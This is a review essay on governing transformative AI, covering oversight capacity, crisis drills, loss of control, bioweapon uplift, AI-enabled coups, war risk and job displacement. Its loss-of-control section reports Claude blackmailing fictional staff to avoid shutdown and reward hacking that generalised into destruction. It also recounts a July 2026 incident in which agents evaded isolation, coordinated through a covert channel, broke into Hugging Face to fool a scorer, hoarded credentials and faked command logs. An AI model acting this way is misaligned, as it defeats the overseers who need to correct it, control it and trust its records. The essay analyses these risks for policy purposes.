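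- A technology with such large military uses will need some government oversight in the end.
- The institutions to provide that oversight will take years to build.

Winter and Bullock's preview version included a fifth claim, that the benefits of transformative AI would probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance. They were right to drop it from the case for building capacity, since a pessimist has at least as much reason as an optimist to want competent regulators. But their case against restricting AI now still relies on a similar assumption, the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm.

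They object that people who would leave everything to the market tend to assume, without saying so, that AI won't become very powerful. They accept that governments overregulated nuclear power stations, at great cost. But hardly anyone concludes from this that private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons, and transformative AI could matter as much to armies. If some regulation is inevitable, companies should also prefer that competent people write it, because an unprepared government is likely to panic and regulate badly.

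Winter and Bullock are equally critical of the precautionary principle. In its strictest form, the principle forbids any action that might be dangerous until its proponents prove it safe, which would rule out transformative AI for the foreseeable future. Winter and Bullock object that regulation can also do harm, that authoritarian states would continue the research, and that AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. These points count against a ban by democracies alone, but much less against a ban that also bound authoritarian states. They dismiss that broader ban mainly as politically unrealistic.

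The measures are modest. Companies would report regularly to a government office on their most advanced models. The Biden administration proposed such a rule, but it lapsed after Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Laws in California and New York instead make developers publish their safety policies. Reporting to the government could show officials, but not competitors, the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. Independent auditors could later check that companies were following their own policies.

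With legal protection, employees could disclose what the reports leave out. California protects employees who report lawbreaking, but its newer protection for warnings about catastrophic AI risks applies only to staff whose job is to deal with those risks. An engineer in another department might get no protection for disclosing a serious danger that broke no law. Such a danger could easily arise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software, and Winter and Bullock think releasing such a model to the public without warning anyone would probably have been legal. They support a bipartisan federal bill to close this gap in whistleblower protection.

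Governments would also need to test models for themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Winter and Bullock consider even the British budget far too small. They want higher pay, faster hiring and perhaps a reserve corps of outside experts the government could call on in an emergency. Finally, companies need to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A government can't decide how to control a dangerous system if a foreign power has already copied it. Officials could write detailed security standards and make them a condition of federal contracts.

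The "radical" part is how much Winter and Bullock want governments to spend. They think a measure with only a 5 per cent chance of helping would be worth many times the resources it uses, and that governments should put almost unlimited money, effort and political capital into this work. This is reasonable enough for money, but less so for political capital and skilled staff, because a legislature that spends six months on a measure that will probably fail has six months less for something better.

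### Whether governments would use it in time, and whether they would abuse it

A government can have good information and still fail to act. Winter and Bullock use the International Energy Agency as an example of how people misjudge exponential growth. The agency had plenty of energy statistics, but for over a decade it kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry grew by about 25 per cent a year.

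Deciding in advance what will prompt action would help, because each advance on its own looks too small to act on. Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI automating half the labour of machine-learning researchers. But people would argue over whether the condition had been met, just as OpenAI and Naam describe the same agents' abilities very differently. A company that wanted to avoid the trigger could quote whichever measure showed that it hadn't been reached.

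The opposite worry is that governments would use their new capacity too eagerly, or against their own citizens. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They cite the dispute between Anthropic and the American Department of War, in which they think the government was misusing powers meant for wartime and foreign enemies to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet a president might need those same powers in a real emergency. Winter and Bullock would rather expand testing and reporting, which do more to protect citizens than to threaten them, and forbid officials to use AI systems that will carry out illegal orders.

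Winter and Bullock draw the line in a sensible place, but their other safeguard is weaker than it sounds. In America they rely on oversight by Congress and the White House, and the White House is not much of a check when the president is the one abusing the power. Someone else could also take control of the capacity. An office that knows which models are the most capable, and how companies guard them, would be useful to somebody planning a coup. Winter and Bullock think such outcomes are unlikely, and they may be right, but the information would remain after the government that collected it was gone.

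### Standing emergency arrangements

Without new emergency powers, a lot depends on what companies and agencies have already agreed to do. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), Isaak Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argues that they have agreed on very little. Developers' safety policies specify which capabilities will lead a company to add safeguards or withhold a model. These policies are mostly about preventing harm, and each covers one company. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself. Nobody would know how dangerous it was, and the policies contain no plan for who should do what.

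Mengesha argues that a company that prepares for a shared emergency pays the full cost, while everyone benefits. Companies also like to keep their options open. He compares this with laboratory games about climate change, in which players stopped contributing enough to avert a disaster when they didn't know where the danger point was.

AI lacks emergency arrangements that other fields have. The International Health Regulations set time limits for countries to report outbreaks, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so officials don't have to argue about terms during an incident. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would write a set of scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan saying what would make them act, what they would do and what resources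 they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts in the plans, then run drills. Companies might post a bond they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

Comparing plans can reveal conflicts between them. For example, a developer might plan to shut down its model during a large cyberattack, while a hospital network plans to use that model to repair its systems. Mengesha's paper argues for the idea but doesn't test it, and he acknowledges how it might fail. Companies could file impressive plans they couldn't carry out, and everyone might then feel safer than they were. Drills would catch some of these plans. He also thinks the registry could start with a few willing participants in one country, which makes it easier to try than most proposals in this field.

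Crisis rehearsals have already begun. Girven, of the American research organisation RAND, reports that his team ran 52 two-hour games over about a year, using nine crisis scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members facing an AI-related crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on a series of exercises about a biological threat to recommend better disease surveillance and early warning, stronger counterintelligence, and ready-made playbooks for the American government.

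### What business and civil society can do

Organisations outside government could do much of the preparation. In the RAND study *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) start from the view that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time, since private firms do most of the advanced research and technology moves faster than legislation. To find steps that organisations could take under existing laws and market conditions, they reviewed selected literature, interviewed people working in business and civil society, and observed five tabletop exercises. They found three kinds of useful work.

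The first is managing risks inside the companies that build and use AI. Leading developers, cloud providers and firms using AI for high-risk purposes could have a dedicated risk team, a formal way to pass warnings upwards, and a written safety case (an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use). A small firm could start by naming an executive responsible for these risks, listing where it uses AI, and making sure a person can override the system on important decisions. Outside those companies, large customers, investors and insurers could make safety a condition of doing business. Employers, unions, charities and professional bodies could plan for workers who need new jobs, help communities withstand shocks, and give the public reliable information.

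The study's method is suited to finding feasible ideas but can't show that any of them reduces risk, and Cibralic and colleagues call their findings early. *Beyond Regulation*, an online response to a RAND report with the same three roles, objects that the report relies too heavily on firms that use AI and on voluntary corporate governance. Winter and Bullock, writing about industry standards in general, make the related point that a group of companies may write better rules than a government could but has no legal power over a member that breaks them when billions of dollars are at stake. A large customer can at least refuse to buy. This problem affects the plans for displaced workers least, because an employer or a union can carry them out whether or not the developers behave well.

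## Which sudden disasters could cut the transition short?

Drills, reporting rules and treaties only help if people can still use them. To explore what could prevent that, Amodei imagines in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that a country of 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appears somewhere in the world around 2027. Its citizens think ten times as fast as anyone else. This "country of geniuses in a datacenter", as he calls it, represents one AI model running as millions of copies, which could work separately or together.

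Amodei then lists five things a national security adviser should worry about. The country might have hostile aims of its own. It might obey anyone who hired it, including terrorists. A dictator or a company might own it and use it to seize power. Even if it were peaceful, it might put huge numbers of people out of work, or change the world fast enough to destabilize it in other ways. The last two worries mostly involve slower damage. The first three could end the transition abruptly, as could a war between states that fear being overtaken or a conflict between AI systems.

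### Loss of control

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that disaster is close to the default outcome. Developers train a model until its behaviour scores well rather than writing its goals directly, and the drives that produce that behaviour may lead the model to act quite differently once it is more powerful. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, an idea called instrumental convergence. A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would therefore have reason to take the resources people need to live and to stop anyone switching it off, and nobody would survive to learn from the mistake.

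Amodei thinks this treats a loose argument about incentives as a proof. The argument assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models absorb many humanlike motives and characters from the text they train on. Later training mostly selects among these characters. Amodei has a more general worry that training goes wrong in many strange ways, that some of the resulting behaviour will be persistent, and that some of that persistent behaviour will be destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or decide that humanity deserves to die because people eat animals. He calls this a real risk but denies that it is inevitable, or that first principles show it to be probable.

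In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Amodei of attacking a straw man by inserting the word "inevitably". He also accuses Amodei of appealing to authority by writing that people who don't build AI every day are badly wrong about how often neat arguments fail. Häggström replies that Amodei should give his reasons if his years in the laboratory have shown him that the grim predictions drawn from instrumental convergence will probably turn out wrong, to humanity's benefit.

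Experience inside AI companies doesn't settle the question in Amodei's favour either. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed him. Amodei's point about inherited characters is still substantive and fits present models fairly well, but it may fit later models less well if more of their training consists of long tasks that reward results.

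Some of the evidence comes from experiments on Anthropic's model Claude. In one, Claude was told that it was about to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees responsible. In another, Claude cheated on training tasks after being told not to, and then became destructive in other ways, apparently because it had come to see itself as a bad person. Anthropic fixed the destructive behavior by telling Claude that cheating was welcome. Critics say that such experiments entrap the model. Amodei answers that the second experiment used real training environments, and that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed.

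A case that nobody had staged occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round the controls that separated them from the internet and from one another, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the non-profit Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they had improvised. About 700 of them joined the attack.

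The agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts, such as Fortune (2026), had said they were looking for answers. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was probably outside their task, and carried on. The agents gained nothing, because the scorer did not make the check they were trying to evade.

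There is evidence here for both sides of the argument. OpenAI says that some agents began gathering access and passwords for the group instead of working on their own tasks. Instrumental convergence predicts this, because access and passwords are useful for almost any purpose. OpenAI also found that complicated cheating had become more common during a training run that helped produce the main model involved, and that training had then rewarded it. On the other hand, the agents' aim was narrow and temporary. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They did fake the record of some commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators studied. These were small tests aimed at the scorer, but a person reading the transcript would have seen the same false record.

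OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. An agent first left a message for other agents on 12 May, and a team at the company saw some of this activity later that month. On 5 July security staff began dealing with what looked like a separate problem and accidentally wiped the messages. The agents had a new channel running by 8 July. The alert that exposed them came on 19 July, nearly a week after the break-in at Hugging Face, and by then the agents had full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

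OpenAI could stop these agents once it noticed them, so it had not lost control in the strictest sense. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, still considers the incident a significant loss of control, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Russell has a point, since OpenAI could not use its ability to stop the agents until it noticed them.

The best reason for optimism is that failures like this one may come early and do limited damage, so that developers can learn from them. The damage here was modest, and OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. OpenAI had removed safeguards from models it was asking to hack, and has since promised stricter isolation, more monitoring and, for a time, less training. But developers can only learn from failures they notice. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was in a test. When researchers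 altered another model's internals so that it stopped treating its situation as a test, it behaved worse.

A more capable group of agents could use the same abilities to stay hidden inside an AI company. They might tamper with the monitoring and influence the training of their successors while the company handed over more of its work. In September, Amodei warned that a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. His forecast is about what agents could do, but they would also need an aim that lasted beyond a test, and the July agents showed little sign of one. METR's evidence on this is limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked at about a week of activity and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts.

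### Mass-casualty weapons

Even perfectly obedient AI would be dangerous in the hands of someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible. Amodei argues that such people have usually lacked the skill, while those with the skill have had careers and a lot to lose. One exception was the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people in Tokyo in 1995 with nerve gas it had made. But even the most skilled attackers he mentions could not make a contagious weapon. He fears that AI could coach an ordinary person through making one over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer. He is more worried about biology than about cyberattacks because a disease spreads by itself, while vaccines and treatment take time to organise.

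The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that hardly anyone may attempt a biological attack. Such an attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim, and takes months of patient laboratory work, which doesn't suit most people who commit mass murder. He thinks this is weak protection, since some terrorists are patient and the motive needs to arise only once. Other barriers are weak too. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make genetic material to order supplied a sequence from the 1918 influenza virus.

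*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much AI helps novices with laboratory work in biology. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to use the internet plus leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group.

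Those percentages are 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so the trial can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through nearly every stage. In cell culture, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. On a task that required choosing DNA sequences and materials, the models often gave wrong answers. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

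A calculation with invented figures shows how much the risk varies across that range. Suppose five groups a year try to start a pandemic and each has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding. Over ten years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. If AI multiplies each group's chance by 1.4, the total rises to 51 per cent. At the two ends of the range, it would be 31 and 73 per cent. The trial also couldn't measure whether AI would lead more people to try.

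AI already helped novices much more with biology problems solved on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, so some of the novices' shortfall came from not knowing how to use the models well. Together, the two studies suggest that in mid-2025 a lack of practical skill still held novices back, even after AI had removed much of the difficulty of finding things out.

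That may no longer be true. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and the best models have improved a lot since. A better model could stop giving wrong sequences and materials, though users' poor manual skills would remain a problem for longer. People have also had another year to learn how to use AI. Hong and colleagues' result is good evidence that AI had not made novices dangerous by mid-2025, but it is weak evidence about AI at the end of 2026. There is no comparable public trial of newer models.

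### Seizure of power

Dictators need other people to carry out their orders, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Amodei worries that AI could remove this limit. Armed drones could replace the soldiers. AI could read everyone's messages to find the disloyal, and influence each citizen's opinions over years. It could also advise the ruler on strategy, as what he calls a "virtual Bismarck".

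*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group might seize power in an established state. A head of government could insist on military AI that obeys him personally instead of the law. An executive at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later buys. Or a few people could keep the most capable model to themselves and use it to plan a coup, while everyone who might resist had only weaker models. Each route avoids the usual difficulty of a coup, which is persuading enough people to join without any of them revealing the plan.

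Several groups with good AI could guard against this by watching and checking one another. Amodei replies that such defences need AI as capable as the attacker's, and that a developer whose AI builds its own successor might pull too far ahead for anyone to match. The leading American companies' best public models were still nearly level in November 2026, which counts against a runaway lead so far, although their private models may be further apart. Even a balance between countries would not protect citizens from their own government, because each state could have powerful AI while its people had none.

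Nobody is known to have attempted a coup of this kind, so the evidence is indirect. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI needed about ten weeks to understand what its own agents were doing, even though nobody in the company was trying to hide it. A hidden loyalty that an insider had planted carefully would probably be harder to find.

Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other states with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. He would deny China advanced chips and arm democracies with AI, while forbidding them to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. He gives China's record of repression a lot of weight in his ranking. The routes Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe depend more on access to the best systems, and by that measure the danger comes mainly from people in the United States.

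### War between states that fear being overtaken

A country that expects a rival to get superintelligence first has a reason to act before that happens. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang say they think this could keep the peace. No state would make an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, they argue, because it would know that others could sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

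Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. AI progress, by contrast, is gradual and mostly hidden. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate the speed-up there. A foreign intelligence service would have less information and might strike too early or too late. It could also misread an accident. IBTimes UK reports that in November 2026, after technical failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation regulator, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on television that a contact of his thought superintelligence might be to blame. Mullin was 98 per cent sure that the failures weren't cyberattacks, and investigators found ordinary causes.

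Deterrence can also fail when both sides have accurate information. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a country has an even chance of winning a war today but would lose the equivalent of a fifth of everything at stake by fighting. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3, to that country. If it waits and its rival pulls ahead, its chance of winning falls to 10 per cent. It would then expect to lose more than it gained by fighting, so it would have to accept even an offer of nothing. A promise of 40 per cent would leave both better off than a war now, but the rival would have no reason to keep that promise, or a power-sharing agreement, once it was ahead.

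The United States had the only nuclear weapons for four years and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve that monopoly, which is some reassurance. But a state that expected to lose its independence permanently would have a stronger motive to attack than the Americans had. Amodei adds to the danger, perhaps without meaning to, by suggesting that AI might learn to find nuclear submarines. A government that believed this would have a reason to strike while its own submarines were still safe.

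### Conflict between AI systems

States may eventually leave much of their bargaining to AI, and even skilled negotiators can fail to agree. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* notes that the American and Soviet governments both regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe in 1962 and still came close to one. Aligning each AI system with its own side's wishes would not remove the risk that negotiations fail.

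Suppose one AI system makes another a final offer of 35 per cent of a disputed territory, which it considers fair. The other refuses anything below 40 per cent as a fixed policy, because a negotiator known to accept less invites exploitation. They go to war, although both would have preferred almost any division. Greater intelligence wouldn't help them choose a standard of fairness, and every standard favours somebody. People also differ over what is fair. In experiments where one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer, Western university students usually offer 42 to 48 per cent on average, while the average across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent.

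AI systems might arrive at a common standard through their own reasoning, especially if early failures did little damage and gave developers time to adjust. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this is possible but would prefer developers to agree on compatible designs beforehand, while none of them knows who a particular rule will favour.

The Hugging Face agents mostly cooperated, and some even risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest, though one complained that another had ignored its requests to pause. Nearly all of them were copies of one model, so this is weak evidence of how systems from rival developers would get along. It is more useful for judging a popular safety proposal, having AI systems monitor one another. Amodei doubts that this is enough because similar training could make the systems fail in the same way, and in July many copies of one model did join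 the same misconduct.

### When escaping one danger raises another

Measures against one of these disasters can make another more likely. Giving everyone access to the best AI makes a coup harder but may make it easier to create a plague at home. Watching users closely enough to catch a would-be poisoner gives a government some of the surveillance tools that Amodei fears. The threat of sabotage encourages states to hide their data centres or put them under military guard, which makes it harder for outside inspectors to find misbehaving AI agents there.

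The sharpest conflict is over how fast to go. Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead of China so that a dictatorship doesn't control the first country of geniuses, but staying ahead leaves less time to find out what the agents are doing. Suppose that hurrying makes a dictatorship 10 percentage points less likely to be first, but makes extinction through loss of control 3 points more likely. If permanent tyranny and extinction are equally bad, hurrying is worthwhile only if a dictatorship that was first would have more than a 30 per cent chance of making its rule permanent and worldwide. Someone who thinks extinction is worse should require a higher chance. So two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about whether to hurry, because they disagree about how likely China would be to make its rule permanent and worldwide.

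The calculation also treats China's speed as fixed. If the democracies hurry and China speeds up in response, the risk of tyranny may fall by less than 10 points, while both sides run a greater risk of losing control.

Häggström objects more fundamentally to a few executives making this choice for everyone. He thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

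## Could society break down even if AI stays under control?

Even if Amodei's "country of geniuses" obeyed every order, it could put people out of work faster than they could find new jobs, and change the world too fast for institutions to cope.

### Why speed matters for jobs

Economies destroy and create jobs all the time. How well people cope depends on how quickly jobs disappear compared with how long it takes to find new ones.

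Suppose AI eliminates 0.25 per cent of jobs each month, on top of ordinary turnover, and each displaced worker takes six months to find another job. After six months, 1.5 per cent of the workforce would be looking for work because of AI. That share would then stop rising, because displaced workers would be finding jobs as fast as others lost them. If AI eliminated 1 per cent of jobs each month instead, the share would level off at 6 per cent. That would raise the American unemployment rate from a little over 4 per cent to about 10 per cent, roughly its peak after the 2008 financial crisis.

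A quarter of all jobs would disappear in 25 months at the faster rate, compared with more than eight years at the slower one. The faster rate would probably also make finding work take longer, because four times as many people would be applying for vacancies. If everyone still found work in six months, the total time lost would be the same at both rates, but concentrated in fewer years. If the search took a year, losing 1 per cent of jobs a month would add 12 points to unemployment. People without wages also spend less, so firms that have no use for AI would start laying off staff too.

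New jobs may also be slow to appear. *AI and the Two Margins of Work: Why Job Losses Show Up Before Job Creation* (2026) uses American data from 1978 onwards to separate employment in existing firms from that in firms that entered later. Existing firms can cut jobs within weeks, but new firms have to be founded before they can hire. If businesses adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, this delay matters much less.

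### The British Industrial Revolution

Economists often look to Britain's Industrial Revolution to see how new technology affects workers. In *Engels’ pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) calculates that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845.

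On Allen's account, the new machines made capital more valuable, so profits rose. Factory owners invested much of their profits in more machines. By the middle of the nineteenth century, there was enough capital for wages to rise along with productivity. Workers eventually benefited, but many who were adults in 1780 died before then.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this. He finds that Allen's method should have given a 39 per cent rise in output per worker, and that Allen's own cost-of-living index gives an 18 per cent rise in wages. Two other sets of estimates put the rise in wages at 35 and 46.5 per cent, which would leave little or no gap between the growth of wages and output per worker, although Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them.

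The more important disagreement is about labour's share of national income. Allen estimates that it fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth. Crafts estimates that it rose slightly, from about 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860. Both use the same wages, but Allen adjusts them for the prices of what workers bought, while Crafts adjusts them for the prices of what the economy produced, including cotton goods, which were rapidly getting cheaper. Crafts's method is the right one for calculating labour's share, and he had better data, but Allen's picture would have matched the experience of families who spent most of their wages on food.

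The population grew about three times as fast between 1770 and 1820 as it had earlier in the century. Crafts estimates that in earlier times such growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter. *When Did Growth Begin?* also attributes the stagnation in wages to rapid population growth. The machines may therefore have been pushing wages up while the growing number of workers held them down.

The episode is a poor guide to AI for two other reasons. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4 per cent a year in the sixty years after 1770, so Crafts tells economists to look elsewhere for an example of rapid labour-saving technology. The recovery Allen describes also depended on machines that needed people to run them. If AI could do nearly all work, investing the profits would mostly create more AI workers.

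*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sketches a simple model in which wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Early on, AI can make the remaining human tasks more valuable, but wages fall once too few of those tasks are left. If that is right, healthy wage growth over the next few years would be weak evidence that wages will hold up later.

### The labour market in 2026

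Nobody has yet found mass unemployment caused by AI. The most closely watched study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the American payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms employing between 3.5 and 5 million people from January 2021 to June 2026. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent overall and 4 per cent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI. That gap grew by about 0.05 percentage points a month, only a fifth of the slower rate in the example above, though this is a net figure that includes new jobs as well as lost ones.

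Young workers did much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the rest. This left employment in the exposed jobs 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with a 15 per cent shortfall in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The decline came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and it was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks outright instead of to help with them.

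Brynjolfsson and his colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. Their sample leans towards large firms, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the results, adds that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

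The main rival explanation is remote work. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They point out that the jobs AI could affect are largely those people can do from home. Software developers, for example, rank near the top for both AI exposure and suitability for remote work, while janitors rank near the bottom. Inexperienced staff who work remotely learn more slowly and are harder to supervise, so firms have less reason to hire them.

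Lambert and Schindler found that AI and remote work, when analyzed separately, each seemed to explain a similar fall in the share of new hires going to junior workers. When they analyzed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Other evidence also suggests that young workers' job problems have causes besides AI. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring started falling about six months before ChatGPT came out. Federal Reserve researchers estimate that remote work could account for as much as 64 per cent of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic, according to Fortune (2026). Temple University (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay among new workers in jobs suited to remote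 work, but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI.

However, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues still find a gap after controlling for remote work. They count jobs, while Lambert and Schindler compare junior hires with senior ones and have no data after 2025. Remote work probably explains a good part of the early decline. It is a less convincing explanation for why the gap was still widening in June 2026, unless firms were still adjusting to remote work.

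Research on graduates gives less cause for alarm. Fairlie and Wu (2026) find no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates, according to *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026). The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. This makes a generally weak job market look like a more likely explanation than AI.

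Unemployment figures can understate the problem, though, because a law graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites Federal Reserve figures for the second quarter of 2026 that put unemployment among recent graduates at 5.6 per cent and underemployment at 42 per cent. It also cites a spring survey in which employers planned to hire 5.6 per cent more graduates from the class of 2026, after planning a 2.4 per cent cut the previous autumn. Firms that stop training juniors, whatever the reason, will eventually run short of the experienced staff they still want.

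### Taxes after automation

If AI did displace workers on a large scale, governments would have to support them while collecting less tax on wages. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country's income is 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners of capital. A 30 per cent tax on wages and a 15 per cent tax on capital income raise 24. If workers' share falls to 30 and capital's rises to 70, the same rates raise only 19.5.

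The country could make up the difference by raising the tax on capital income to about 21 per cent, or it could keep its tax rates unchanged if the economy grew by about 23 per cent. Supporting the displaced workers would cost more, but a country with AI this capable should be able to afford it. Collecting the money is harder, because companies can shift profits abroad and a country that loses jobs to AI may have no AI developers to tax.

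In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Korinek and Lockwood describe two stages. In the first, AI displaces human labour, and taxes on consumption could become the main source of revenue. The owners of AI companies pay sales tax when they spend their profits, and a government can collect it wherever its people shop. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic, which had no say in the paper.)

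In the second stage, autonomous AI systems produce most economic value and use up a growing share of it themselves, for example by buying chips and electricity to expand. Much of the economy's output would never be sold to human consumers, so consumption taxes would no longer raise enough. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing these systems to harvesting, where taking more now leaves less to grow. For example, an AI economy growing by 20 per cent a year would be about 38 times as large after twenty years. If a tax slowed its growth to 15 per cent, it would be about 16 times as large. The best tax rate depends on how much people care about the future compared with the present.

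Korinek and Lockwood also examine several popular proposals. Governments could tax robots, computing power or tokens, the small units of text that AI models read and write. Tokens are easy to count, but a tax on them would apply at the same rate to a student's homework and an automated law firm's work. A sovereign wealth fund would own shares on behalf of citizens, which works best if the government buys them before they become expensive. Under a windfall clause, a developer promises in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. *Korinek & Lockwood — Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a summary of the paper, adds that they would not tax the normal return on capital but would tax what people earn from owning things in fixed supply, such as land, radio spectrum and unique datasets.

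Governments have rebuilt their tax systems before. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, lists the welfare state, the modern income tax and value added tax as responses to major economic shifts, and notes that some came late. If jobs disappeared at 1 per cent a month, a delay of even a few years would do great harm.

### Gradual disempowerment

Replacing everyone's lost wages through taxes on AI companies would still leave people dependent on the government, and the government dependent on those companies. The government would no longer rely on its citizens' work for revenue, so it wouldn't have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people, and that AI could remove that need.

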